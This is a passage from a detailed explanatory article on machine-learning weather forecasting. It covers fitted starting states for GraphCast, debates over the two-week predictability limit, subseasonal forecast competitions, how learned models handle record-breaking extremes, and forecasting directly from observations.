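where x is the starting state and η sets the size of the adjustment. Training a network uses the same calculation, but there the network's coefficients change and the weather data stay fixed. GraphCast needs two starting states six hours apart. In the version that Vonich and Hakim used, with a grid spacing of one degree, these contain more than ten million numbers. Fitting a whole month at once is difficult because the error depends on the starting state in a very irregular way, so they lengthened the forecast gradually.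 A 32-day fit takes 575 rounds and about four hours on one graphics processor, whose memory allowed no longer period.

Vonich and Hakim fitted all 732 forecasts over 14 days. After ten days, the squared error was on average 86% lower than in forecasts started from the unadjusted ERA5 state, equivalent to a root-mean-square error about 63% lower. Even the least improved forecast had 77% less squared error.

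They fitted another 61 forecasts, one for every sixth day of the year, each over 32 days. The forecasts' ACC for 500 hPa height stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, about three times as long as in ordinary learned forecasts, and some skill remained until day 33. The error after 15 days was about as large as that of an unadjusted forecast after five.

The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in an analysis, roughly 0.3 °C for the temperature about 1.5 km up and 0.4 metres per second for the west–east wind near the jet stream. On average, they added moisture and rising air to the tropical rain belt and made the subtropics drier, with more sinking air. This strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloon measurements also suggest that this circulation is too weak in ERA5, so part of the adjustment may correct a real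 error. But adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2%, so nearly all the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date.

Longer fits also required more exact arithmetic. When Vonich and Hakim started GraphCast from nearly identical states, the difference between the forecasts shrank at first, then doubled about once a day from day 3. At that rate, the effect of an adjustment grows about 2,000-fold between day 3 and day 14, and about 130-million-fold by day 30. An adjustment of less than a thousandth of a millimetre to the 500 hPa height could change that height by 100 metres on day 30. Calculations with about seven significant digits are too coarse for such small adjustments, so Vonich and Hakim used them only for the 14-day fits and used about 16 digits for the 32-day fits.

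### What a fitted start can show

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because step 2 uses the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and present their result as proof that such starting states exist. They leave open whether anyone could find those states in real time.

Their existence is weaker evidence of predictability than it seems, because one can fit a chaotic rule to events that nobody could predict. Lorenz's simplified rule for successive peaks turns a number M into 2M if it is below one half and into 2 − 2M if it is above. If numbers below one half count as heads and numbers above it as tails, then for any record of 30 coin tosses, some starting number makes the rule reproduce all 30 results. But one can find this number only after the tosses, and it has to be right to about one part in a billion. A number with seven digits can reproduce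 about 23 tosses and one with 16 digits about 53, much as longer weather forecasts needed more digits.

GraphCast's task was harder than matching a series of coin tosses. A 32-day forecast contains 64 times as many numbers as the two starting states, although many of them are closely related. A network that badly misrepresented the large-scale flow could hardly have matched so much of the weather from any starting state. The experiment is good evidence that GraphCast can produce a realistic month of large-scale weather, but it does not show how far ahead one could forecast from a starting state known only approximately.

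Vonich and Hakim go further and suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large-scale flow only weakly. They take the standard theory to mean that, because errors grow fast at small scales, no starting state should give a skilful forecast beyond about two weeks, yet they found many that do. If they are right, the lack of fast error growth in learned forecasters would not necessarily be a fault.

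However, the theory concerns starting states with small errors, and it allows a perfect model with an exact starting state to forecast perfectly. GraphCast's coarse grid leaves out storms that would alter the real large-scale flow, but fitting can compensate for them in advance because it uses the outcome. The coin example works the same way, since each toss is a new random event that the rule contains no information about. The results are therefore compatible with either view of the small scales.

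GraphCast also can't measure a limit set by fast error growth unless it reproduces that growth realistically. Selz and Craig's first test raised the same problem for Pangu-Weather, which would significantly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is, according to LMU Munich.

### How much of the gain belongs to GraphCast

If the adjusted states were closer to the true state of the atmosphere, they should also improve other models' forecasts. In the heatwave case, they improved Pangu-Weather's ten-day forecast about as much as GraphCast's. Vonich and Hakim concluded in 2024 that compensating for GraphCast's own errors was not an important part of the adjustment.

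The researchers changed their minds after seeing results from a larger sample. The adjustments improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts most on day 4, when they reduced the squared error by an average of 21%, though some forecasts became worse. On the same day, they reduced GraphCast's squared error by 62%. A 21% reduction in squared error lowers the root-mean-square error by 11%. If errors double every two days, that extends the forecast range by about eight hours.

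The transfer put Pangu-Weather at a disadvantage because the model takes only one of the two starting states, doesn't use vertical motion or rain, and has a finer grid, to which the adjusted data had to be interpolated. Still, Vonich and Hakim now think the adjustments both improve the starting data and correct for GraphCast's own faults. A map of how much the adjustments vary shows a faint outline of the mesh on which GraphCast calculates.

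A more serious suspicion is that the method exploits quirks of the network. Tiny changes to a photograph, for example, can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Vonich and Hakim reply that such changes are designed to increase a network's error, whereas their adjustments reduced it. The error also settled at a similar minimum in every case, even with ten times as many rounds. Each 14-day fit also had to match 56 successive states. They add that the average adjustment makes physical sense.

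They also checked for smoothing, which can lower the squared error without improving a forecast. For most variables, the departures from the seasonal average stayed about as strong as in ERA5. In 12 more cases, they replaced ERA5 with NASA's reanalysis, MERRA-2, and got similar improvements. These checks make it unlikely that the improvements are purely a numerical artifact, but every test still fitted the forecast to a known outcome.

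Outside experts raised some of these doubts when the first version of the study appeared in 2025. They cautioned in *30-day forecast?*, a news article in *Science* (Voosen, 2025), that the adjusted starting states may not be states the atmosphere was really in. Amy McGovern, a meteorologist and computer scientist at the University of Oklahoma, was more optimistic. She told Voosen that breaking the limit in principle "means that AI will be able to do this someday". But a forecaster would have to identify the right starting state from observations alone, and the experiment provides no way to do that.

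A useful next test would be to run an equation solver, preferably one that represents storm clouds directly, from the adjusted states. A large improvement in its forecasts would suggest that the states are closer to the truth, because a solver has different faults from GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim mention a test with traditional models as future work.

### A limit of 129 days?

The meteorologists Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth estimate an upper limit of 129 days, give or take seven, without measuring error growth. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* explains their reasoning. In theory, one could forecast a closed atmosphere forever if its present state were perfectly known. But the real atmosphere absorbs sunlight, whose finest details are random at the quantum level. This randomness adds noise that destroys information about the smallest motions first, then about larger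 ones. Zhang and Toth assume that the atmosphere is no longer predictable once incoming energy has replaced all the energy in it.

A rough calculation gives a similar time. The air above each square metre of the Earth's surface holds about 2.5 billion joules of energy, and the Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. At that rate, sunlight would take about 120 days to replace the energy.

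The weak point is the assumption that replacing the atmosphere's energy takes as long as destroying the information. Nearly all of that energy is heat and gravitational potential energy. The winds hold only about a two-thousandth of it, and friction removes that amount in about a week, so the replacement time depends heavily on which energy one counts. In Lorenz's theory, a disturbance at the smallest scales also reaches the large weather systems long before sunlight has replaced the atmosphere's energy. Quantum noise is present from the start, so it would be enough to cause the limit of about two weeks.

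Toth objects that earlier studies also made somewhat arbitrary assumptions, because nobody can observe the tiny initial errors or follow them fully in a model. Even so, 129 days is at most a ceiling. Zhang and Toth themselves allow for at most 57 more days of skilful forecasts, with skill in the rest of the period too weak to detect today. Toth told Physics World that the limit "has a theoretical feel to it".

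### Predicting a day and predicting an average

Forecasters issue useful forecasts three or four weeks ahead, but these describe the general weather over a period. Rowan Sutton, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, told Meteorological Technology International that nobody will be able to say a month ahead whether a particular day will be sunny or rainy. He hopes to be able to say that a very wet and windy period is likely.

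An average is easier to predict because passing highs and lows partly cancel out, while slower influences persist. Suppose unusually warm water in the tropical Pacific raises the expected temperature in a distant town by 1 °C for a month. Passing weather makes daily temperatures vary around that expected temperature with a standard deviation of 4 °C. If each spell of weather lasts about three and a half days, a week contains two independent spells and four weeks contain eight.

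| Forecast for | Variation from passing weather | Chance of being warmer than normal |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 4.0 °C | 60% |
| The average of one week | 2.8 °C | 64% |
| The average of four weeks | 1.4 °C | 76% |

The forecast in this example depends only on the ocean, which changes slowly enough to stay unusually warm all month. The forecaster knows nothing about the individual highs and lows.

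Soil and snow can have similar effects. Dry soil has less water to evaporate, so more of the sun's energy warms the air. The stratosphere, the layer above most of the weather, matters mainly in winter, when strong westerly winds normally circle the pole there. A sudden stratospheric warming can weaken or reverse these winds and affect the weather below for weeks.

In the tropics, the main influence is the Madden–Julian Oscillation (MJO), a large area of storms that moves eastward around the globe in 30 to 60 days. It sends out waves that change the weather far from the equator. Peings, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *Subseasonal Forecasting and MJO Teleconnections in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* that fast-moving MJO events are easier to predict than slow or stationary ones. Some periods are therefore more predictable than others, and meteorologists call the more predictable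 ones windows of opportunity.

Even averages are difficult to forecast two to six weeks ahead, a range some meteorologists call a "predictability desert". ECMWF explains that most of the information in the starting state is gone by then, while the influence of the ocean and land is still weak.

### Learned forecasts for weeks three to six

Over these weeks, learned forecasters are now about as good as the best solver. Peings and colleagues compared ECMWF's solver with a learned forecaster from NVIDIA and with the hybrid NeuralGCM, using 447 starting dates between October and March from 2004 to 2023. From week 3 onwards, all three had similar skill in predicting the MJO and the large-scale flow over the North Pacific, although the NVIDIA model and NeuralGCM had been trained only for much shorter forecasts. Skill outside the tropics remained low in all three, and some of the test years were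 also in the training data. About 1.3% of the NVIDIA model's forecasts became unstable and produced impossible values, such as temperatures below absolute zero, so Peings and colleagues discarded them.

ECMWF designed AIFS-SUBS, the experimental model it introduced in December 2026, for this range. A six-week forecast takes 42 of its 24-hour steps, rather than 168 six-hour steps, so fewer errors accumulate. The model has extra levels in the stratosphere and forecasts the heat radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere, which shows where the MJO's storms are. Its probability forecasts match those of ECMWF's solver from week 2 to week 6, and it predicts the MJO's storms skilfully for about eight days longer than the solver does.

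Seventeen days ahead, 45 members of the real-time ensemble from ECMWF's model predicted the sudden stratospheric warming of 10 November 2026. Such events happen only a few times a year, so one year of forecasts is too short for a fair test. ECMWF therefore kept the years 2007 to 2011 out of the training data to test the model on them.

Forecast claims at this range are modest. For example, a forecast from 29 November put temperatures in Christmas week about 1 °C above normal for most of Europe. ECMWF presented this as a shift in the odds and made no prediction for any particular day.

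### The AI Weather Quest

In August 2025, ECMWF launched the AI Weather Quest, a real-time competition for such forecasts. Each week, teams forecast average temperature, average air pressure and total rainfall for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. They estimate the probability of each of five categories, ranging for temperature from very cold to very warm, that are equally common in the historical record for that time of year.

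The competition uses the ranked probability skill score (RPSS):

RPS = Σ (Fₖ − Oₖ)²

RPSS = 1 − RPS of the forecast / RPS of equal chances

Fₖ is the forecast probability that the outcome falls in category k or a lower one. Oₖ is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. A forecast that gives every category a 20% chance scores 0, and a perfect forecast scores 1.

Suppose a forecast gives the five categories, from coldest to warmest, chances of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%. It scores 0.36 if the week turns out very warm and −0.47 if it turns out very cold. Even if the stated odds are right, such forecasts score only 0.08 over many weeks. A forecast with correct odds can therefore score low because it contains only a little information about the coming week.

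Two accounts of the autumn 2025 season name different researchers but describe the same winning team. MIT News' *Decoding the Arctic to predict winter weather* credits a team working with Judah Cohen, a research scientist at MIT. MicroEnsemble's *AI Weather Quest*, on the website of Lester Mackey of Microsoft Research, reports first places for Mackey's team. Cohen and Mackey are both corresponding authors on the paper behind the news, *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026), which *Nature* published in October.

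The team's entry, MicroDuet, came first for all three variables and both periods that autumn. It beat 34 teams, the solvers of six forecasting centres, a combination of those solvers, and ECMWF's learned models. For rainfall it scored 0.06 to 0.07, while each of the six solvers scored worse than a forecast of equal chances, even after the usual correction for systematic errors. MicroDuet also came first overall in both periods the following winter.

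MicroDuet improves existing forecasts and does not simulate the atmosphere itself. It starts from ECMWF's solver ensemble and a version of it already corrected by a neural network. One part of the method learns from past forecasts how the probabilities tend to be wrong at each place and time of year. Another blends the forecast with recent observations and the seasonal record. Guan and colleagues average the two results. *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (2022) introduced an earlier method that corrected the forecast values themselves, and used it to identify windows of opportunity in the United States.

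In tests on the years 2016 to 2024, correcting ECMWF's solver in this way gave temperature scores 26 to 37% higher and pressure scores 16 to 32% higher than ECMWF's own correction. The scores before this improvement were only about 0.06 to 0.11. For exceptionally wet weeks around recorded floods, the uncorrected solver scored only 0.04 to 0.06, and the method raised its scores by 76 to 92%.

Some news coverage makes these gains sound larger than they are. Winn (2026), in *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, writes that the method doubled forecasting accuracy, but it doubled a small skill score. For AIFS-SUBS, Guan and colleagues raised the average score from 0.03 to about 0.06. The forecast's error therefore fell from 97% to about 94% of the error of a forecast that gives every outcome an equal chance. Winn also writes that forecasts at this range now beat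 the seasonal averages for the first time, but ECMWF's corrected solver had already done so for temperature and pressure.

MIT News attributes part of the success to Arctic indicators that Cohen has studied for decades, such as Siberian snow cover in October, but Guan and colleagues' outline of the method lists only model forecasts, recent observations and the seasonal record as inputs. In November 2025, MicroDuet predicted a severe cold spell in the eastern United States in mid-December that ECMWF's corrected solver missed. This is encouraging, but the scores over whole seasons are stronger evidence than one event.

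Cohen told Winn that he never completely believed in the two-week limit, because the atmosphere keeps returning to certain patterns and one pattern tends to lead to the next. MicroDuet's results support the idea that past patterns contain useful information about weeks three and four. The results are consistent with a two-week limit for daily weather, because MicroDuet forecasts the odds for a whole week rather than the weather on any day within it.

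## What happens when the weather is unlike anything in the training data?

Chaos has little effect on the first day or two of most forecasts, because errors in the starting state need time to grow. A learned forecaster could still go badly wrong that early if the weather were more extreme than anything in its training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list this failure separately from the missing butterfly effect. Solving the equations can help most in this sense of "critical regime". Researchers use the term "gray swan" for an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

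### Interpolation and extrapolation

Interpolation means estimating a value between known ones, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond them. For example, a cubic metre of air can hold at most 9.4 grams of water vapour at 10 °C, 17.3 grams at 20 °C and 30.4 grams at 30 °C. Someone who knew only these three values might estimate others by drawing a straight line through the last two, or a parabola through all three.

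| Temperature | True value | Straight line | Parabola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 23.0 g | 23.9 g | 23.2 g |
| 40 °C | 51.1 g | 43.5 g | 48.7 g |
| 50 °C | 82.8 g | 56.6 g | 72.2 g |

At 25 °C, both curves are within 4% of the true value. At 50 °C, the parabola is 13% too low and the straight line 32% too low. The three known numbers don't show which curve to trust above 30 °C, but anyone who knows the physical law can calculate the value at 50 °C as easily as at 25 °C.

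A neural network is a much more flexible curve with the same problem, since the training data largely don't determine how it behaves outside their range. With weather, that range is harder to define. Every global weather map is new, but usually only because familiar features appear in a new arrangement. The network has to extrapolate when a feature is stronger than any in the data.

### Training without the strongest storms

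The cleanest test is to remove the strongest events from the training data and see whether the network can still forecast them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They used FourCastNet, NVIDIA's early learned forecaster, and ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015.

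The lower the pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. In ERA5, pressure below 988 hPa corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above on the five-step hurricane scale, and pressure below 970 hPa to Category 5. Sun and colleagues removed every state with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, so they also made a control set by removing a random quarter but keeping all the strong storms. In each of two more sets, they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin. They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

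| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed | About the same |
| All strong tropical cyclones removed | Far too weak, with pressure barely below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed from the western Pacific only | Western Pacific storms strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Strong storms removed from the North Atlantic only | North Atlantic storms strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |

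Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a single day in 2023. Sun and colleagues ran 255 forecasts of it with each kind of network. In almost all the forecasts from the full and control networks, Lee reached Category 5. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. When the forecasts started later, with the storms already strong, these networks weakened them towards the range of pressures in their training data.

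The usual scores would not have revealed this fault, because all the networks forecast global weather and weaker cyclones about equally well. A forecaster using the faulty network would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and seen no sign that anything was wrong.

The remaining training data still contained many lows outside the tropics that were as deep as the removed cyclones. But those lows draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour. Wind and pressure are also related differently in the two kinds of storm. A network could apparently learn about strong typhoons from strong hurricanes, but not from winter storms. Even the transfer between oceans was incomplete, since FourCastNet trained without strong western Pacific storms matched the version trained on all the data for only three of the 13 storms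 there.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Above the layer of air slowed by friction with the surface, the forces in a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a pressure surface, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the speed of the wind around it, g is gravity, and f is the strength of the Coriolis effect. The push towards the low pressure in the centre balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces. ERA5's storms satisfy this equation, but the forecast storms did not within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the training data included strong storms. The networks trained on all the data still forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, so the missing examples are a better explanation for the other networks' failure than the missing balance.

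The experiment is strong evidence that FourCastNet didn't extrapolate from weaker cyclones to stronger ones. Sun and colleagues expect newer models, which learn in much the same way, to have the same weakness, but they tested only FourCastNet, which is small by current standards. They also caution that other kinds of extreme weather may be easier to learn from weaker examples.

### Twice the record rainfall in Dubai

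On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain, about as much as it normally gets in a year and a half, as Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100 by 100 km square around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest such value between 1979 and 2021 was 33 mm.

Two learned forecasters predicted this event well. According to *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast still forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead. ECMWF's solver was also quite accurate. FuXi got the timing and place right five days ahead but predicted only about 25 mm. One day ahead it predicted 44 mm, so its forecasts could also exceed the local record.

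The rain was unprecedented for Dubai but not for the Northern Hemisphere, where storms of the same type had brought up to 126 mm in 12 hours to other places between 20° and 50° north. Sun and colleagues propose that the networks had learned from those storms, a process they call translocation, rather than extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai. A 2026 review, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, also notes that a local record may have precedents elsewhere in a global training set.

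To test translocation, Sun and colleagues trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped the rainfall in similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm in 12 hours. They left the data for Dubai unchanged. GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai then fell to just above 30 mm, although the model still put the low-pressure system in the right place and its general accuracy hardly changed.

This shows that GraphCast applies what it learns about storms in one place to storms in another. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate. Capping the rain left the heavy storms in the data and taught the network that even very moist, violent storms bring at most 30 mm. It should therefore predict about 30 mm for Dubai, whether or not it could have extrapolated from weaker storms. The cyclone experiment avoided this problem by removing the strong storms altogether. Doing the same with GraphCast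 would have meant retraining it from scratch, which was too expensive.

GraphCast also underestimates some events within the range of its training data. The five heaviest rainfalls from storms of this type between 2020 and 2023 reached 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. Its five-day forecasts for them peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although the training data contained heavier cases. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to smoothing. A forecast that is too weak for a record event therefore does not by itself prove that the model failed to extrapolate.

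In 2025, Hong Kong had a record four rainstorms of the highest warning level within eight days. Chan and Kwok (2025) found in *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong, China* that global learned forecasters captured two of the four, in some cases a week ahead.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Single events can support opposite conclusions about learned forecasters. In a May 2026 presentation, Zhang and colleagues noted that these forecasters predicted a North American winter storm in 2021 well but did worse than ECMWF's solver on that summer's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest.

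*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test, using every local record in the test years 2018 and 2020. A record was a temperature or wind speed near the ground beyond anything in ERA5 for that place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. On land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each grid point counts separately at each time, so one heatwave can produce thousands of records. Even so, only about one temperature in 1,100 was a heat record.

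Zhang and colleagues compared high-resolution forecasts from ECMWF's solver, the IFS, with those from the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The learned models mostly had smaller errors over all weather in 2020. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the IFS had smaller errors at almost every forecast range. Its advantage was largest in the first few days, when chaos matters least.

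The learned forecasters usually forecast too little heat for heat records, too little cold for cold records and too little wind for wind records, and they predicted too few records overall. Two days ahead, their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, and conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. The errors of the IFS grew much less with this margin, and hardly at all for cold records.

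### Damping can look like a cap

This pattern can arise without any cap. Suppose daily temperatures in a town typically differ from normal by 5 °C, and a solver's forecast departures are just as large and have a correlation of 0.9 with the real ones. A network with the same information, trained on squared error, would multiply each of the solver's forecast departures by 0.9. This reduces the overall root-mean-square error slightly, from 2.24 to 2.18 °C. But on extremely hot days, the network's forecasts fall short by much more than the solver's, as the table shows for normally distributed temperatures.

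| Observed temperature | Average shortfall, solver | Average shortfall, network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C above normal | 1.0 °C | 1.9 °C |
| 15 °C above normal | 1.5 °C | 2.9 °C |
| 20 °C above normal | 2.0 °C | 3.8 °C |

The network is more accurate than the solver on average but less accurate on extremes, and it underpredicts heat by an amount that grows in proportion to the heat. Because the same damping applies every day, the error doesn't jump when temperatures pass the old record. The solver also underpredicts extreme heat, because days that turn out extremely hot are usually ones on which the forecast was too cool.

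Picking out extreme outcomes favours models that forecast extremes often, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases in which both GraphCast and the IFS had forecast a record. The IFS still did better. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that the ranking depends strongly on the score, and that learned forecasters are generally ahead when the score penalises false alarms more than misses. It also finds that all the models contain similar amounts of information about extremes.

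*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) removes the effect of damping by using the same method to convert each model's forecasts into probabilities, based on what happened after similar forecasts. GraphCast and FuXi were then the most informative in most settings, even for thresholds at the level of past records. The method fits the conversion to the same data it uses to score the forecasts, so the results measure how much information the forecasts contain rather than how well anyone could have used it at the time.

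The reference data matter too. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid. For heat and cold records two days ahead, the three learned forecasters had smaller errors than the IFS when compared with ERA5, but the IFS was best when compared with ECMWF's own operational analyses. For the strength of record winds, the IFS was better with either reference. The evidence against the learned forecasters is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

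### Learned ensembles beyond the record

Unlike a single damped forecast, an ensemble can give a record a realistic probability even if its average stays below the record. But Zhang and colleagues expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble extrapolating because they learn from the same data. Physics World reports that the team is now testing such ensembles.

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's solver ensemble for 2022. To score only the part of a forecast above the previous record, they raised every lower temperature in the forecasts and observations to that record, then calculated the CRPS as usual. A forecast scores worse if it misses a record or predicts one that doesn't happen.

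For heat records two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than the solver ensemble. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to between 2 and 10%. It was larger for temperatures far above the old record, reaching 55 to 62% two days ahead when the margin was two standard deviations of the local monthly extremes. Only 28 cases were that hot, so this last result is little evidence of how well the ensembles forecast extreme heat. Most of the gain came from days without such heat, when the solver ensemble raised too many false alarms. Averaged over all cases, the probability it gave these extremes was about eight times their actual frequency.

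Cold records provide better evidence, with 203 cases at the same margin. All four learned ensembles scored better than the solver ensemble on those cases. For wind, three of the four beat the solver ensemble at the old record, but two lost their advantage at larger margins and longer ranges.

These scores used ERA5 as the reference. Against ECMWF's operational analyses, three of the four learned ensembles generally did worse than the solver at the old heat record, though most did better than it again at larger margins above the record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* helps settle which did better on heat because it also uses measurements from weather stations. In that study, learned ensembles beat ECMWF's in every region and at every range tested, even after ECMWF's forecasts were statistically corrected.

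### Why a hurricane's track is easier than its strength

In an extreme event such as a tropical cyclone, a learned forecaster can predict the storm's position well but underestimate its peak winds. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested FGN, a learned ensemble from Google DeepMind, on storms from all ocean basins in 2025. They measured how much probability each ensemble gave to the storm's actual position. FGN did better than ECMWF's solver ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, and a version of GenCast did better for 78%. FGN also placed the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately. But both learned ensembles underestimated the peak winds, whereas the solver's were on average within 10% of those in ECMWF's analyses.

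A cyclone's track depends mainly on the large-scale winds that carry it. These winds are not rare, even when the storm is, so forecasting the track of a record storm may require little extrapolation. In the FourCastNet experiment, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted the tracks of Category 5 storms about as well as the networks trained on all the data.

Unusual typhoon tracks are harder for AI models to predict. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* finds that, for storms from 2020 to 2024, Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better overall than traditional numerical models, but not for rare sudden turns such as those of Typhoon Khanun.

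A storm's strength depends on what happens near its centre, often over a few tens of kilometres, and can change very fast. In September 2026, Hurricane Polo grew from a tropical storm to Category 5 within 24 hours off the Pacific coast of Mexico. *Why AI has trouble predicting hurricane intensity* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) explains that capturing such changes requires much more detailed data than global datasets usually provide.

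ERA5 gives the average wind over a grid cell about 31 km wide. If the wind blows at 70 metres per second in a third of the cell and at 40 in the rest, the average is only 50. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) concludes that networks trained to imitate ERA5 cannot directly reproduce the observed strength of cyclones. A network can learn its data perfectly and still make every strong cyclone too weak, so this error is not a failure to extrapolate, and more years of ERA5 would not correct it. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the peak winds in FGN and GenCast stayed close to those in ERA5 even after further training on ECMWF's more detailed analyses.

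### Whether the limit is fixed

Learned forecasters can predict weather beyond a local record. GraphCast and AIFS did so by a wide margin in Dubai, and learned ensembles now forecast record heat better than ECMWF's solver ensemble. But few of these records strictly test extrapolation, because the training data usually includes similar weather from other places. A 40 °C afternoon would break records in much of northern Europe, for example, but ERA5 contains many such afternoons in Spain and India.

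Forecasting an event stronger than any of its kind anywhere in the training data is harder. FourCastNet failed to do this, and no experiment has yet shown that another learned forecaster would succeed. Sun and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a model can do this has to demonstrate it. However, the same network design succeeded when the training data included strong storms from another ocean and failed when they were left out. This suggests that the limit comes from the contents of the training data, which researchers can change.

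Waiting for more observations would be slow because the strongest events are rare. Jonathan Weare, one of Sun's co-authors, says in a University of California article by Lerner and Cerf that longer datasets "aren't going to work" and that researchers need smarter ways to generate data. One way is to simulate extreme storms with a solver and add them to the training set. In an essay about their work, Sun and colleagues also suggest looking for relationships that hold in every region and building them into the networks.

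Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, create unobserved storms by making small changes to the starting state of a real one, much as Vonich and Hakim adjusted starting states to improve forecasts. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In their altered version, it swung west towards the United States, as Sandy did in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They did the same with four other Atlantic hurricanes. One use they propose for such storms is as training data, but a network trained on them would also learn any errors of the model that produced them. This is a particular concern if that model is itself a neural network, because Sun and colleagues note that generative networks have not yet produced realistic extremes beyond their own training data.

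Climate change makes the problem more urgent. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that heat records on land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate, and that unprecedented heat is emerging fastest in the tropics. Translocation is least likely to help in the hottest places, because a new record there may have no precedent anywhere else.

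## Where is solving the equations still needed, and can it be combined with learning?

The laws of physics still hold in unprecedented weather, which is one reason to keep solving the equations. Forecasting ordinary weather also requires solvers, because most learned models depend on them for training data and starting states. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*, write that ECMWF's AIFS still has a "hard dependency" on the centre's data assimilation.

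The solver contributes most where observations are sparse. If nobody has measured the wind over a stretch of ocean, data assimilation can infer it from the pressure. At 45° latitude, a pressure drop of 1 hPa over 100 km goes with a wind of roughly 8 metres per second, above the layer of air slowed by friction. The reanalysis then contains the inferred wind, and a network trained on it learns the relationship between pressure and wind. *Learning from nature* (2025) makes the general point that learned forecasters aren't given the equations, but much of their training data comes from a model that solves them.

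Networks also inherit the faults of these data. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, note that analyses have known biases in rainfall and surface temperature. A new global analysis appears only every six hours, so the latest one is always between 6 and 12 hours old. According to Boucher and colleagues, ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations. Better starting states could extend forecasts by more days than a better model could, so several groups are trying to forecast directly from observations.

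### Forecasting directly from observations

ECMWF's experimental network GraphDOP (*GraphDOP*, 2024) learns from observations alone. It takes 12 hours of measurements and predicts what the instruments will record over the next 12, including the radiation that satellites will detect. The first part of the network combines the measurements into 1,024 numbers at each point of a grid with about one-degree spacing. Training alone determines what these numbers represent. The second part advances them three hours at a time, and the third turns them into predicted measurements for any place.

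In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) tested GraphDOP on June 2022 against a version of the IFS with the same grid spacing. In the northern middle and high latitudes, GraphDOP's error in temperature near the ground started at 1.8 °C, against 2.4 °C for the IFS, and stayed smaller until day 4. Its near-surface wind forecasts were better for all ten days. Higher up, the two were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which GraphDOP's errors grew faster. Its errors were also larger in winter.

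The comparison near the ground favours GraphDOP, because it was trained on the kind of station measurements used to score it, while the IFS forecasts averages over grid cells. The version of the IFS used here also had a coarser grid than the operational one. Results higher in the atmosphere are a better test of whether GraphDOP has learned how the atmosphere moves, and there the IFS is still more accurate after about the first day.

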